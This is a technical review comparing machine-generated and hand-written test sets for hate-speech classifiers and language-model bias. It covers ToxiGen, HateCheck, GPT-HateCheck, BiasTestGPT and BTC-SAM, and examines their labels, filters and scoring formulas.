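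A larger check of 8,960 statements shows how often GPT-3 wrote what the prompt called for.

| | Ordinary statements | ALICE statements |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt gave a harmless statement | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Toxic prompt gave a toxic statement | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| At least one worker saw a reference to the intended group | 70.4% | 78.3% |

Workers therefore judged about four in ten of the ordinary statements labeled "toxic" to be not toxic. The dataset is balanced by prompt but not by toxicity. If half of the ordinary statements came from each kind of prompt, these rates imply that only 29% to 34% of them are toxic. A tester who trusted the labels would mark a classifier wrong for correctly classifying the mislabeled statements as not toxic.

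The last row matters more for fairness. For almost 30% of the ordinary statements, no worker saw a reference to the group the prompt was about, so those statements can't reliably test how a classifier treats that group. The problem also varies by group. In the smaller sample, 97% of the ordinary statements meant to be about LGBTQ+ people mentioned them, compared with 67% of those meant to be about Jewish people.

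The workers made mistakes too. They rated a message of thanks to an online men's movement as harmless, probably because they did not recognise the movement as misogynistic.

Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, called ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" and relabeled the statements. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, took the easier approach of filtering them. Hartvigsen and colleagues had trained a classifier on the 8,960 human ratings and published its score for every statement. The Twitch audit used only statements for which this score strongly agreed with the prompt's label. This should remove many bad labels, but it also removes statements that are hard to classify, and a test needs some of those.

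### HateCheck and its 29 functions

ToxiGen can show that a classifier misses hate against a group, but not what kind of sentence it misunderstands. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had already written tests by hand that show the kind of sentence in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate, then chose 29 functions, meaning specific things a classifier should get right.

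Eighteen functions cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and hate phrased as a question. The other 11 cover harmless messages that resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a hateful statement. Others negate a hateful claim or quote an insult to condemn it.

Most of the 3,728 messages come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labeled each message. Their agreement was 0.93 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

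The classifiers had the most difficulty with harmless messages. Perspective recognized only 3.8% of the negated hateful statements as harmless. Accuracy also differed between groups. One classifier correctly labeled 34.9% of the template messages about women, compared with 69% to 74% of the same messages about each other group.

The templates use the same sentences for every group, so they leave out hostility specific to one group. Röttger and colleagues say future tests could add such content, for example misogynistic tropes.

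### Writing an instruction for each function

In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) wanted more varied and realistic messages for the same functions and groups. They covered 24 of the 29 functions, leaving out the five about unusual spellings. They generated the messages with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so they could describe the messages they wanted instead of collecting examples.

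Each prompt specifies a number of messages and a short instruction for writing them, such as to make factual statements about the group that are neither positive nor negative. Jin and colleagues started from HateCheck's definition of the function. If that didn't work, they reworded it and, if necessary, added one example from HateCheck, as they did in 12 of the 24 final prompts. They tuned the instructions on messages about black people, then used the same wording for the other groups, with 40 messages for each combination of group and function.

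GPT-HateCheck's instructions took much less preparation than ToxiGen's hundreds of hand-picked sentences. They also let the researchers ask for a particular kind of harmless message, which a list of examples conveys only indirectly.

### Using an entailment model to check the messages

GPT-3.5 did not always follow the instructions, so Jin and colleagues checked its messages with an entailment model. Such a model estimates whether a text implies a second statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They wrote hypotheses for each function, such as "That text is a question." They compared only the scores for implication and contradiction, and kept a message if it passed every test for its function.

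The function "non-hate expressed using negated hateful statement" needs a more elaborate check. One message that passed was "Trans rights are not a threat to society."

1. The entailment model tests the hypothesis "That text contains a negation." The word "not" satisfies it.
2. A program deletes the negation words, using a dictionary. The message now makes the opposite claim.
3. The entailment model tests whether the altered message contains hate speech against trans people. It should, because the original was supposed to negate something hateful.

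Another check is whether the message is about the right group. "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" failed at the first step because, although harmless, it contains no negation and so can't test whether a classifier handles negation.

None of these steps tests whether the original message is harmless. A hostile message with an unrelated "not" could pass, because it would still be hostile after the program deleted the word.

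The filter reduced 5,874 candidate messages to 4,731. It kept 91% of the messages about black people but only 74% to 83% of those about each of the other groups. This difference may be because Jin and colleagues had tuned the instructions on messages about black people.

### Whether the messages fit their functions

For the human check, Jin and colleagues used all 795 candidate messages about trans people and 156 that were not aimed at any of the seven groups, but none about the other six groups. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was hateful, and three judged whether it fit its function. A PhD student, serving as an expert, judged the fit separately.

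| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Intended label correct, crowdworkers | 91.48% | 92.65% |
| Fits the function, crowdworkers | 76.77% | 78.57% |
| Fits the function, expert | 83.28% | 88.57% |

The filter hardly improved the labels, which were already mostly right, but it did more to improve how well the messages fit their functions. By the expert's figures, about 160 of the 951 messages did not fit their function before filtering, compared with about 85 of the remaining 744 afterwards. The filter thus removed roughly half of the messages that did not fit, but most of the messages it removed did fit.

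The judgements of fit are not very reliable. The crowdworkers' kappa was 0.63 for hatefulness but only 0.05 for fit, which is barely better than chance. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but all three workers agreed on only 49.3% of the messages. Jin and colleagues suspect that the workers did not read the guidelines carefully, and they consider the expert more reliable. They may be right, but the 88.57% figure rests on the judgement of that one expert.

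GPT-3.5 failed at two functions that involve slurs. One calls for harmless words that look or sound like a slur but mean something else. For trans people, it generated "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" The other calls for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves with pride or affection. It generated "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. This was partly because the prompt included "trans" in its list of slurs for trans people.

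Both messages passed the filter. For reclaimed slurs, the filter checked whether the message was about the speaker and not negative, but did not check whether it contained a slur. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to write the tests for these two functions. This gap is serious for fairness testing because a classifier that flags reclaimed slurs silences the people the slurs are aimed at. On HateCheck's hand-written tests, Perspective correctly classified only 28.4% of the reclaimed slurs.

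A newer project, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), had even more trouble with fit when making tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers first produced template messages with the help of translators, then gave a language model three to five of them at a time as examples, and it wrote 19,802 new messages. Native speakers checked 400 of the new messages and rated 72% as high quality, compared with 83% of the template messages they checked.

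Fit to function got the lowest scores, from 0.47 out of 1 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai. The 72% apparently doesn't take fit into account, since Indonesian also reached 72% despite its low score for fit. The share of messages that test what they are supposed to is therefore probably lower. These results come from a smaller generator and other languages, so they don't contradict the expert's 88.57%, but they show that adding a few good examples doesn't guarantee fit.

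Ng and colleagues also chose their generator partly because it refused fewer requests, and they warn that the remaining refusals may skew the tests. They left out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that resemble slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a hand-written extension to ten languages, had done the same because most of those languages have no direct equivalents for these terms.

### What perplexity says about naturalness

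Jin and colleagues measured the variety of their messages with self-BLEU, the average BLEU score of each message against the rest of the set. Lower scores mean more variety. For runs of up to four words, GPT-HateCheck scored 0.594 and HateCheck 0.761. The generated messages are clearly more varied, but HateCheck is easy to beat on this measure because it repeats each template for seven groups. A comparison with real comments would have been more informative.

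Their evidence for naturalness is weaker. They used perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word wᵢ after reading the words before it. If the model were always torn between 20 equally likely words, the perplexity would be 20. Measured with GPT-2, the average was 21.52 for GPT-HateCheck and 67.47 for HateCheck. Jin and colleagues took the lower figure to mean more natural text.

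But low perplexity is also typical of machine writing. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity than people's answers, also measured with GPT-2. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) explains that language models tend to write text that other language models assign a high probability to. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) uses low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote a text. However, the difference holds only on average. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), the mean perplexity for 200 samples was 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text, with a wide spread in both groups.

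ToxiGen gives another reason to doubt that perplexity measures naturalness. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 23.5 for the ALICE statements and 105.3 for the ordinary ones, leaving out extreme values. GPT-3 wrote both kinds, so the more than fourfold difference came mainly from the procedure for picking words. If high perplexity meant unnatural text, the ordinary ToxiGen statements would be less natural than HateCheck's templates, yet crowdworkers thought humans had written nine in ten ToxiGen statements.

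It would be better to ask people how natural the messages sound. HateCheck's annotators could flag messages as unrealistic, and they flagged only 23 of 3,901, each only once. Jin and colleagues did not ask their crowdworkers about naturalness. Ng and colleagues asked native speakers, who rated the template messages as more natural than the generated ones in all four languages. The difference was large in Indonesian (0.93 against 0.71) and negligible in Vietnamese. GPT-HateCheck's messages may still sound more like real comments than HateCheck's do, but their perplexity is not good evidence for that.

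### Whether the generated tests are harder

To see whether the new tests find weaknesses that the old ones miss, Jin and colleagues ran both on HateBERT, a classifier based on a language model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Its accuracy was lower on GPT-HateCheck than on the old tests for 13 functions and higher for 8. For the other three, the difference was under 3%.

| Kind of function | Less accurate on GPT-HateCheck | Less accurate on HateCheck | About equal |
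|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The generated tests are harder mainly when the message is hateful. GPT-3.5 often expressed hostility without slurs or swearwords, for example by phrasing a prejudice as a concerned question, and HateBERT missed many of these messages. For three functions, the difference in accuracy reached about 30%. Some apparent misses may be labelling errors, since crowdworkers disagreed with about 7% of the labels they checked.

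HateCheck's templated harmless messages are usually harder to classify than the generated ones in GPT-HateCheck. HateBERT gave harmless messages an average hatefulness score of 0.633 on HateCheck and 0.356 on GPT-HateCheck. Its average score for hateful messages fell less, from 0.911 to 0.765, so the gap between the two averages was wider on GPT-HateCheck.

Developers should use the generated tests to check whether a classifier misses subtle hate. They would learn more about false alarms from the templates, at least with this classifier.

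### A classifier tuned on ToxiGen fails on GPT-HateCheck

Jin and colleagues tried a version of HateBERT that had been tuned on ToxiGen, and it did far worse than the original, with a macro F1 of 0.33 compared with 0.70. This suggests that hate without slurs was not HateBERT's only problem, because training on ToxiGen should have helped with that.

F1 combines the share of a classifier's "hateful" labels that are right with the share of hateful messages it finds. Macro F1 calculates F1 separately for the hateful and harmless labels and averages the two scores. The tuned classifier labeled most messages harmless. More than half of the messages are hateful, so a program that labeled everything hateful would have scored higher.

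This is surprising because the same kind of tuning had worked well elsewhere. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one. Tuning HateBERT on ToxiGen raised its AUC from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test set. On three sets of human-written texts, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66.

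AUC and F1 can differ because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 depends on which scores fall above the cut-off for "hateful". The tuned classifier may have ranked the messages sensibly but scored nearly all of them too low. Jin and colleagues do not report AUC, so we cannot tell whether it did. Either way, a website that used the classifier at its normal cut-off would miss most of the hate.

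ToxiGen's bad labels probably don't explain this result. Most of the errors are harmless statements labelled "toxic", and training on those should make a classifier flag more messages, not fewer. Perhaps the tuned classifier learned to recognise the style of GPT-3's toxic statements, which GPT-3.5's tidier sentences don't share, but nobody has tested this. The result does show that success on one generated set, even a score of 0.96, may not carry over to another set for the same task.

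Generated training data can transfer better than this. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used eight generators to write messages about 34 groups in the voices of many invented speakers. Several judge models then labeled each message, so the labels did not depend on the prompt. The researchers selected 67,000 of the 791,000 messages as a training set balanced across groups. A small classifier trained on this set reached an average F1 of 77.5% on four other datasets, three of which contain human-written posts. Tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data raised its average F1 from 70.7% to 78.4%.

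Zhang and colleagues found that using several generators and covering many groups both helped, beyond the effect of having more data, so machine-written training text is unlikely to be the problem in itself. The 0.33 figure is for one classifier and one training set from a single generator.

The fourth dataset came from *HateBench* (2025), which found that classifiers did worse on text from newer language models. A generated test set can therefore become too easy as the models people use improve.

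### Comparing groups with generated messages

GPT-HateCheck contains no counterfactual pairs. GPT-3.5 wrote new messages for each group, so if a classifier does worse on messages about women, it may be biased or those messages may be harder. In a follow-up paper, *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) had GPT-4 label the emotions in the messages and found that they differed by group. Hateful messages about Muslims and immigrants mostly expressed anger and fear, while those about black and disabled people mostly expressed disgust.

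This variety was one reason for using a generator, since real hostility also differs from group to group. But it prevents a controlled comparison between groups, so the follow-up used both test sets. The researchers filled each of 333 HateCheck templates with all seven groups and measured how far a classifier's score for each group was from the median for the same template. All the classifiers they tested gave higher scores to messages about gay people, black people and Muslims, and lower scores to messages about women and disabled people.

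They then subtracted each group's average deviation from the scores on GPT-HateCheck. With this correction, Perspective caught 78% of the hateful messages about women, up from 62%, and 75% of those about disabled people, up from 55%, with few extra false alarms. The bias measured with the stiff templates therefore also affected scores on the more varied messages. The correction did almost nothing for two of the other classifiers, whose scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1.

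Templates can still reveal bias in current models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent language models on HateCheck. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless messages, so the suite as a whole is now easy. But on identical templates, two of the models missed hate against women more often than hate against the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

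In their explanations, the models often described a sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but they usually said that the same sentence about another group attacked a protected group. This may explain the gap. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected trait did not close it.

Wang and Song also found that some models seemed to raise more false alarms for certain groups because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. The difference mostly disappeared when they compared only the templates that HateCheck uses for all seven groups, so it was not really bias. The same check is impossible with GPT-HateCheck, whose messages differ from group to group and share no templates.

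## BiasTestGPT: sentences built around word pairs chosen by people

*BiasTestGPT* (Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) uses counterfactual pairs, unlike GPT-HateCheck. People choose the identity terms and concept terms. ChatGPT then writes a sentence containing one of each and rewrites it to refer to another group.

BiasTestGPT tests general language models rather than classifiers. It checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence when the group in it fits a stereotype.

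### Choosing the words

A tester starts with a bias specification, which consists of two lists of identity terms and two lists of concept terms. For example, one specification lists male terms such as "brother", female terms such as "she", science words such as "astronomy", and arts words such as "dance". It treats pairing men with science and women with the arts as the stereotype, and the opposite pairings as the anti-stereotype.

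Fifteen of the 19 specifications came from earlier research. Most of their word lists go back to the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how strongly people associate two ideas. The lists therefore don't depend on what ChatGPT would classify as a stereotype. As with ASTRAEA's grammars, though, the test can find only the biases that someone thought to list.

Kocielnik and colleagues added four specifications about health, including one that links African American patients with smoking and drinking. They based three of these on medical research. For the fourth, they asked ChatGPT to suggest stereotypes about nurses and doctors and then to turn one into word lists, so the generator helped choose the concepts as well as write the sentences.

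The full dataset has 9,236 sentences. Two of the specifications are harmless benchmarks that compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. The other 17 specifications are about people and have 7,236 sentences.

Four specifications compare African American or Mexican American women with European American men. These comparisons change race and gender together, so a high score could come from the model's response to race, to gender, or to the combination.

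### From two words to a pair of sentences

The program works through the concept terms one at a time:

1. It picks an identity term at random and asks ChatGPT for a batch of sentences containing that term and the concept term.
2. It discards every sentence that lacks either exact term.
3. For each remaining sentence, it asks ChatGPT to swap in the matching term from the other group, with "only minimal changes to preserve grammar".
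4. If the concept term still has too few sentences, it picks another identity term and tries again, up to a limit of 40 tries.
5. It moves on to the next concept term, until all of them have enough sentences.

The first prompt also includes the other terms from the same lists and tells ChatGPT to use them only as a guide to meaning. For example, "algebra" and "geometry" should lead ChatGPT to read "addition" as arithmetic. The tester can add a few example sentences, but the method also works without them.

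This procedure covers every concept term but not every identity term. Kocielnik and colleagues considered the identity terms within a list more or less interchangeable. Covering every combination in one of the larger specifications would have taken 2,500 sentences.

ChatGPT included both requested terms in 62.9% of its sentences. In most of the others, it used a variation of a requested word, such as "scientific" instead of "science". The program therefore has to request about 1.6 sentences for each one it keeps.

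Rejecting sentences that don't contain both terms avoids ToxiGen's problem of statements that never mention the intended group. But the check tests only whether the words are present, regardless of what the sentence means. Given the terms "Josh" and "kill", ChatGPT refused and replied, "It is illegal and morally wrong to suggest or plan to kill Josh". This refusal passes the check because it contains both terms.

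### The stereotype score

To measure bias, Kocielnik and colleagues used the stereotype score from *StereoSet* (2020), a crowdsourced test set for language models:

stereotype score = 100 × (pairs where the stereotyped version is more probable) ÷ (all pairs)

One of ChatGPT's sentences is "My brother is fascinated by astronomy and spends many nights stargazing." If the model under test gives this sentence a higher probability than the same sentence about "my sister", its choice counts as stereotyped. For "She is incredibly talented in the art of painting", the choice is stereotyped if the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he". A model that makes the stereotyped choice in 60 of 100 pairs scores 60.

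This score differs from a classifier's failure rate in three ways. The model under test doesn't label anything or make decisions about anyone. There is no threshold τ, so a pair counts the same whether one version is slightly more probable or a hundred times more probable. The ideal score is 50 rather than 0, because an unbiased model should prefer each version about equally often.

Kocielnik and colleagues built a web page where people can enter their own word lists and test a model, and had eight people try it. Some of them weren't sure whether a fair model would score 50%, which is the ideal, or 0%.

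Their confusion is reasonable, because an average of 50 can hide bias. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, point out that we would probably call a person biased if they preferred the stereotyped sentence half the time. They also doubt that a model should count as unbiased if it is prejudiced against women in half the cases and against men in the other half.

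A high stereotype score also does not mean a classifier built on the model will treat people unfairly. *StereoSet* and *CrowS-Pairs* both use sentence probabilities, and *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) cites evidence that such measures correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography. The project page for *BiasTestGPT* gives a similar warning. A company that screens CVs would do better to run the pairs through its own classifier and compare the outputs.

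### Longer sentences and a larger vocabulary

Kocielnik and colleagues compared ChatGPT's sentences with templates and with three sets written by people.

| Test set | Average words per sentence | Different words in 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BiasTestGPT | 15.9 | 1,103 |
| Winogender | 14.5 | 481 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 13.1 | 977 |
| StereoSet | 8.0 | 604 |
| Templates | 3.5 | 262 |

The generated sentences are clearly richer than templates such as "[person] likes [subject]" and more often positive in tone. Their advantage over *CrowS-Pairs* is less impressive. ChatGPT's sentences contain 13% more distinct words than those in *CrowS-Pairs*, but they are also 22% longer, so the larger vocabulary may just come from the extra length.

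The researchers also checked about 1,500 sentences by hand. Two of them listed possible flaws, and two others applied the list to the same 100 sentences and agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.71). One person then labeled the rest. Overall, 19.1% of the sentences had a flaw that could affect the test. The most common flaws were a changed meaning (6.9%) and no real link between the group and the concept (5.0%).

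The categories in this breakdown seem to be mixed up, so the overall rate is more dependable. The paper attributes the 6.9% to misread words, such as "drama" used in a sense other than the art form. But its examples for that category are sentences that reject a stereotype, such as one that begins "It is unfair to label Shereen as promiscuous". The sentence "She has a drama queen's personality" appears under the missing links instead.

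A flaw rate of 19.1% is similar to what crowdworkers found in sentences written by people. When Nangia and colleagues had workers check samples from two crowdsourced sets, the workers approved 80% of the pairs from *CrowS-Pairs* and 62% from *StereoSet*. But Blodgett and colleagues found flaws in nearly all of their *CrowS-Pairs* sample, so these rates depend heavily on how strict the checker is.

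### How much the flawed sentences matter

Kocielnik and colleagues call the flaws infrequent and unsystematic. Their best evidence comes from an earlier version of the system, *AutoBiasTest*, which used other language models as generators. In one set of 1,328 sentences from a small generator, 25.5% had flaws. When the researchers replaced these with clean sentences and measured bias again, most estimates changed little. Removing one kind of flaw at a time changed the estimates by an average of 0.6% to 2.9%.

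This is reassuring, but it concerns a weaker generator whose mistakes were often nonsense, such as "I've got a flea and a poverty in my life." A newer model may make more consistent mistakes, such as repeatedly rewording an insult as a defence of the person, and errors in the same direction don't average out.

The researchers trained a small classifier on 2,636 hand-labeled sentences to find the flaws automatically, but it caught only 8.8% of the sentences with a changed meaning. It caught 68.4% of those with bad grammar, but newer generators rarely make grammatical mistakes. A tester who wants a clean set therefore has to read the sentences. The web page shows the result for each sentence and lets the user edit or delete it.

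### Higher scores on ten models

Kocielnik and colleagues tested ten language models on both the generated sentences and the templates. The models included versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and two models trained on medical text. The generated sentences gave higher stereotype scores than the templates on average, though not for every model.

| Comparison | Generated sentences compared with templates |
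|---|---|
| Average across biases | +3.1% |
| Gender biases | +5.5% |
| Biases involving both race and gender | +6.3% |
| Falcon-7B | +11.9% |
| GPT-2 large | +7.1% |
| BERT base | −0.8% |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | −1.5% |

The researchers also tested whether the differences were statistically significant, but their method overstates how certain the results are. They drew 30 random subsets from each set of sentences and ran a t-test on the 30 scores, as if each subset were new data. Drawing more subsets from the same sentences would make almost any difference significant.

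The two methods also differ on which biases are strong. Across the 15 biases, their average estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. With so few biases, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. If the generated sentences only made the same test more sensitive, they should raise the scores but leave the order of the biases much the same. The low correlation suggests that at least one of the methods measures a lot besides the intended bias.

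### Whether a higher score means a better test

Kocielnik and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign of better detection. They call their method "superior in detecting social bias", and the *BiasTestGPT* project page describes some biases as "much better captured" than with templates. But nobody knows how biased the ten models are, so a higher estimate could be closer to the truth or further from it.

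An example from *AutoBiasTest* shows the problem. The researchers used several sentences to test whether GPT-2 medium associates maths more with "man" than with "woman". These are the results for the word "math":

| Sentence | Stereotyped choice? |
|---|---|
| Template: [person] likes math | No |
| Template: [person] like math | Yes |
| Template: [person] is interested in math | No |
| Generated: The [person] was very good at math. | Yes |
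| Generated: The [person] is good at math. | Yes |
| Generated: The [person] performed very well in math. | No |
| Generated: The [person] has a degree in math. | Yes |

The templates give a score of 33 and the generated sentences give 75. The templates are poor, since nobody writes "man like math". They are also about liking maths, while the generated sentences are mostly about being good at it. A model could link men with ability in maths without linking them with interest in it. Both scores could therefore be accurate measures of different associations, in which case the gap between them would not show that one method detects bias better.

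The researchers have a good argument that random flaws can't explain why BiasTestGPT's estimates are higher, because such flaws would make the estimates too low when a model is biased. A model's choice in a meaningless pair is like a coin toss, which pulls its stereotype score towards 50. If a model makes the stereotyped choice in 70% of sound pairs, but a fifth of all pairs are coin tosses, its score falls to 66. Awkward templates may lower scores for the same reason.

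Pikuliak and colleagues showed that systematic errors, rather than bias against the group, can produce a score well above 50. *StereoSet* pairs sentences about the same group that differ in the concept, such as "All women are lazy" and "All women are diligent". Pikuliak's team added control pairs about the opposite group, such as men, and tested the language model RoBERTa on both sets of pairs.

On the gender sentences, RoBERTa chose the stereotyped word 71% of the time for the original groups and 64% for the controls. On the race sentences, it did so 61% and 58% of the time. Depending on the dataset, the preference was stronger for the control group in 30% to 47% of the cases that *StereoSet* would count as stereotyped. This is partly because the stereotyped words tend to be more common in English, so a language model gives them a higher probability whoever the sentence is about. The slightly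 lower scores for the controls still suggest some real bias, but much less than the original scores imply.

BiasTestGPT avoids the simplest form of this problem. It swaps the group rather than the concept, so it doesn't matter whether "lazy" is a more common word than "diligent". It also balances the two concept lists. A model that always assigns "man" a higher probability than "woman" will make the stereotyped choice in every science sentence and in none of the arts sentences, and so score 50.

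Balancing doesn't remove the effect of other words in the sentence. One of ChatGPT's sentences is "My husband works as a steelworker in the local factory." If a model prefers "husband" to "wife" here, "factory" may be part of the reason. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such details reduce the tester's control. A detail that fits the same stereotype as the concept term tends to raise the score, even if the model only weakly associates men with the term itself.

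The score can also record a stereotyped choice when the sentence rejects the stereotype. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "It is unfair to label Shereen as promiscuous" than to the same sentence about a white man, because people more often need to defend women against that charge.

Generating more sentences would not fix such errors. Kocielnik and colleagues tried between 2 and 12 sentences for each pair of terms. With more sentences, the estimates became more consistent, but their averages hardly changed. Changing the generator can change the results, however. In *AutoBiasTest*, estimates from the two largest generators had a correlation of 0.57 across biases. When they disagree, the higher estimate is not necessarily correct.

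### Testing the measure on models with a known bias

Researchers can check which estimates are right by first building the bias into a model. In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) trained 11 versions each of BERT and a related model, ALBERT. The share of training sentences with male rather than female words ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A good measure of gender bias should rise steadily with that share.

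They compared five measures by how closely their scores followed the known shares. The template measure did worst, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.25. The stereotype score, calculated on crowdsourced sentences, did only a little better, at 0.22 to 0.31. The best measure reached 0.34 to 0.60. These results support Kocielnik and colleagues' distrust of templates but also cast doubt on the stereotype score, which BiasTestGPT uses.

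Kocielnik and colleagues did not test their sentences this way, and the method would have to be adapted first. Training a model on more male sentences makes it favour male words in general, which BiasTestGPT's balanced score is designed to cancel out. A tester would have to vary how often men appear in training sentences about science and women in those about the arts, then see whether scores from the templates or from ChatGPT's sentences follow the change more closely.

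## BTC-SAM: a few examples in place of expert specifications

BiasTestGPT needs people to list the identity terms and concept terms for each bias. In BTC-SAM, Kardkovács and colleagues have the generator produce the concept terms. The user enters only a bias type and the groups to compare, and a few worked examples in the prompts replace the psychologists' word lists. The finished sentences serve as test inputs for sentiment classifiers.

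A tester could therefore check for a bias without knowing which stereotypes go with it. But the content of the tests, as well as their wording, now depends on the generator.

### From a bias type to a test case

Suppose a user enters "gender" with the groups "male" and "female". The system works through these steps:

1. The generator proposes topics and gives a concept term for each group under each topic. For men it suggests "leader", "engineer", "confident", "provider" and "sports". The topics serve only to keep the terms varied, and a program drops any repeats.
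2. The generator receives one identity term and one concept term, here "male" and "leader", and writes sentences about them. One describes a leader who earns "the respect and admiration of his followers". Another begins, "The CEO addressed the company with a confident stance".
3. The generator rewrites each sentence for the other group, with instructions to replace every reference to men and leave the rest alone. The first leader now has "her followers".
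4. The program compares the versions. The sentence about the CEO never mentioned a man, so the generator had nothing to change. Its partner is identical, and the program discards it.

If the user lists five groups, the third step produces four partners, and all five versions form one test case. Additional steps reword the sentences or look for new topics. They produced 4,970 of the 5,898 test cases that ChatGPT wrote.

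The comparison in the last step is a neat way to find sentences that don't mention the group. BiasTestGPT searches for the exact identity term, so it would reject a sentence about "my niece from New York" as a test of attitudes to Americans. BTC-SAM can keep that sentence because the generator will change part of it.

However, this works only if the generator leaves a sentence unchanged when there is nothing to replace. One test case was supposed to be about a Christian. The first sentence praises the biryani at a halal deli in New York, and the second praises the soup at a halal deli in Manhattan. Neither mentions a Christian, but the program could not catch the mistake because the two sentences differ.

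### The examples in the prompts

Only the first two steps use worked examples. Each example has a short input line, such as "4 [gender] [he,she]", and a model answer.

| Step | Bias type | Input | Model answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept terms | Gender | he, she | Four topics, including professions: "CEO" for he, "nurse" for she |
| Concept terms | Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim | Two topics, including professions: "doctor", "banker", "engineer" |
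| Sentences | Gender | he, physics | One sentence, about a brother who wins a research grant |
| Sentences | Gender | she, CEO | Two sentences, one about a Ms. Livingstone who worked her way up |
| Sentences | Nationality | American, hamburger | Four sentences, one about a Texan chef |
| Sentences | Religion | Christian, gun | Three sentences, one about a priest who speaks against guns |

The examples come with instructions to write sentences that express a sentiment or a stance. The instructions also allow indirect descriptions of the group, so the examples mention a brother, a Texan and a priest instead of using the words "he", "American" and "Christian".

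Some of the examples are careless. One of the three answers for "Christian" and "gun" describes a woman fencing with a sword, so a generator that imitates it might leave out the concept term. Others repeat stereotypes, such as the Jewish banker.

Gender has three examples, religion has two and nationality has one. Kardkovács and colleagues list age, disability and sexual orientation as bias types without examples, but their full prompts contain no example about race either, so four bias types have none.

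### How many test cases were invalid

Comparing each sentence with its partner accounted for 87.1% of the filtering, according to Kardkovács and colleagues. It also caught some problems caused by the user's choice of words. For instance, the identity term "straight" led the generator to write about a cousin who "went straight to the court" to play basketball. The sentence had no sexual orientation for the rewriting step to change, so the program dropped it.

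The researchers also tested deliberate mistakes in the input. They listed "Indian" and "Asian" as separate races. When the generator had to rewrite a sentence about an aunt from Mumbai to be about an Asian person, it returned the sentence unchanged. The program also removed such cases, which made up 1.07% of the total.

The total number of test cases the researchers discarded is unclear. They report that 1,279 (17.61%) failed the first round of filtering, and that two of the researchers then read the remaining sentences and removed 635 more. That adds up to 1,914, but they give the total as 2,248.

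The percentage doesn't resolve this. If 1,279 cases were 17.61% of the total, the generator produced about 7,263, and 5,349 should have remained after both rounds, but the published set has 5,898. Depending on which figures are right, between a quarter and just under a third of the cases were invalid.

Kardkovács and colleagues compare their 17.61% favourably with 37.9% for BiasTestGPT. But the 37.9% is close to the share of ChatGPT's sentences that lacked one of the exact words requested, and many of those sentences may have been usable. The comparison also leaves out the invalid cases that the two researchers found by reading. With BTC-SAM, a tester doesn't have to write word lists, but someone still has to read the sentences to find the invalid ones.

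### The detection formula

To compare test sets, Kardkovács and colleagues calculate how often a test case fails on a typical classifier:

detection rate = (1 / (|M| × |T|)) × Σ Σ F(t, m)

M is the set of classifiers, T is the set of test cases, and F(t, m) is 1 if test case t fails on classifier m and 0 if it passes. The two sums run over all the classifiers and all the test cases. If 14 classifiers run 100 test cases each and 154 of the 1,400 results are failures, the rate is 11%. Since every classifier runs the same cases, the overall rate is the average of the classifiers' failure rates.

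A test case fails if any two of its versions receive different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. The researchers mention earlier work that proposed a stricter threshold of 0.05.

They treat a higher rate as a sign of a better test set. This has two problems. One is that invalid cases can raise the rate, because sentences that differ in more than the group are more likely to get different scores. The paper prints 18 pairs that more than one classifier treated differently, and four of them have this flaw:

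- A blind student's "tactile paintings" become an autistic student's "vibrant paintings".
- A gay man becomes a heterosexual woman, which changes the gender too.
- A pastor's soup in a church becomes an imam's biryani in a mosque.
- The fourth is the pair about the halal deli, which the researchers also list among their errors.

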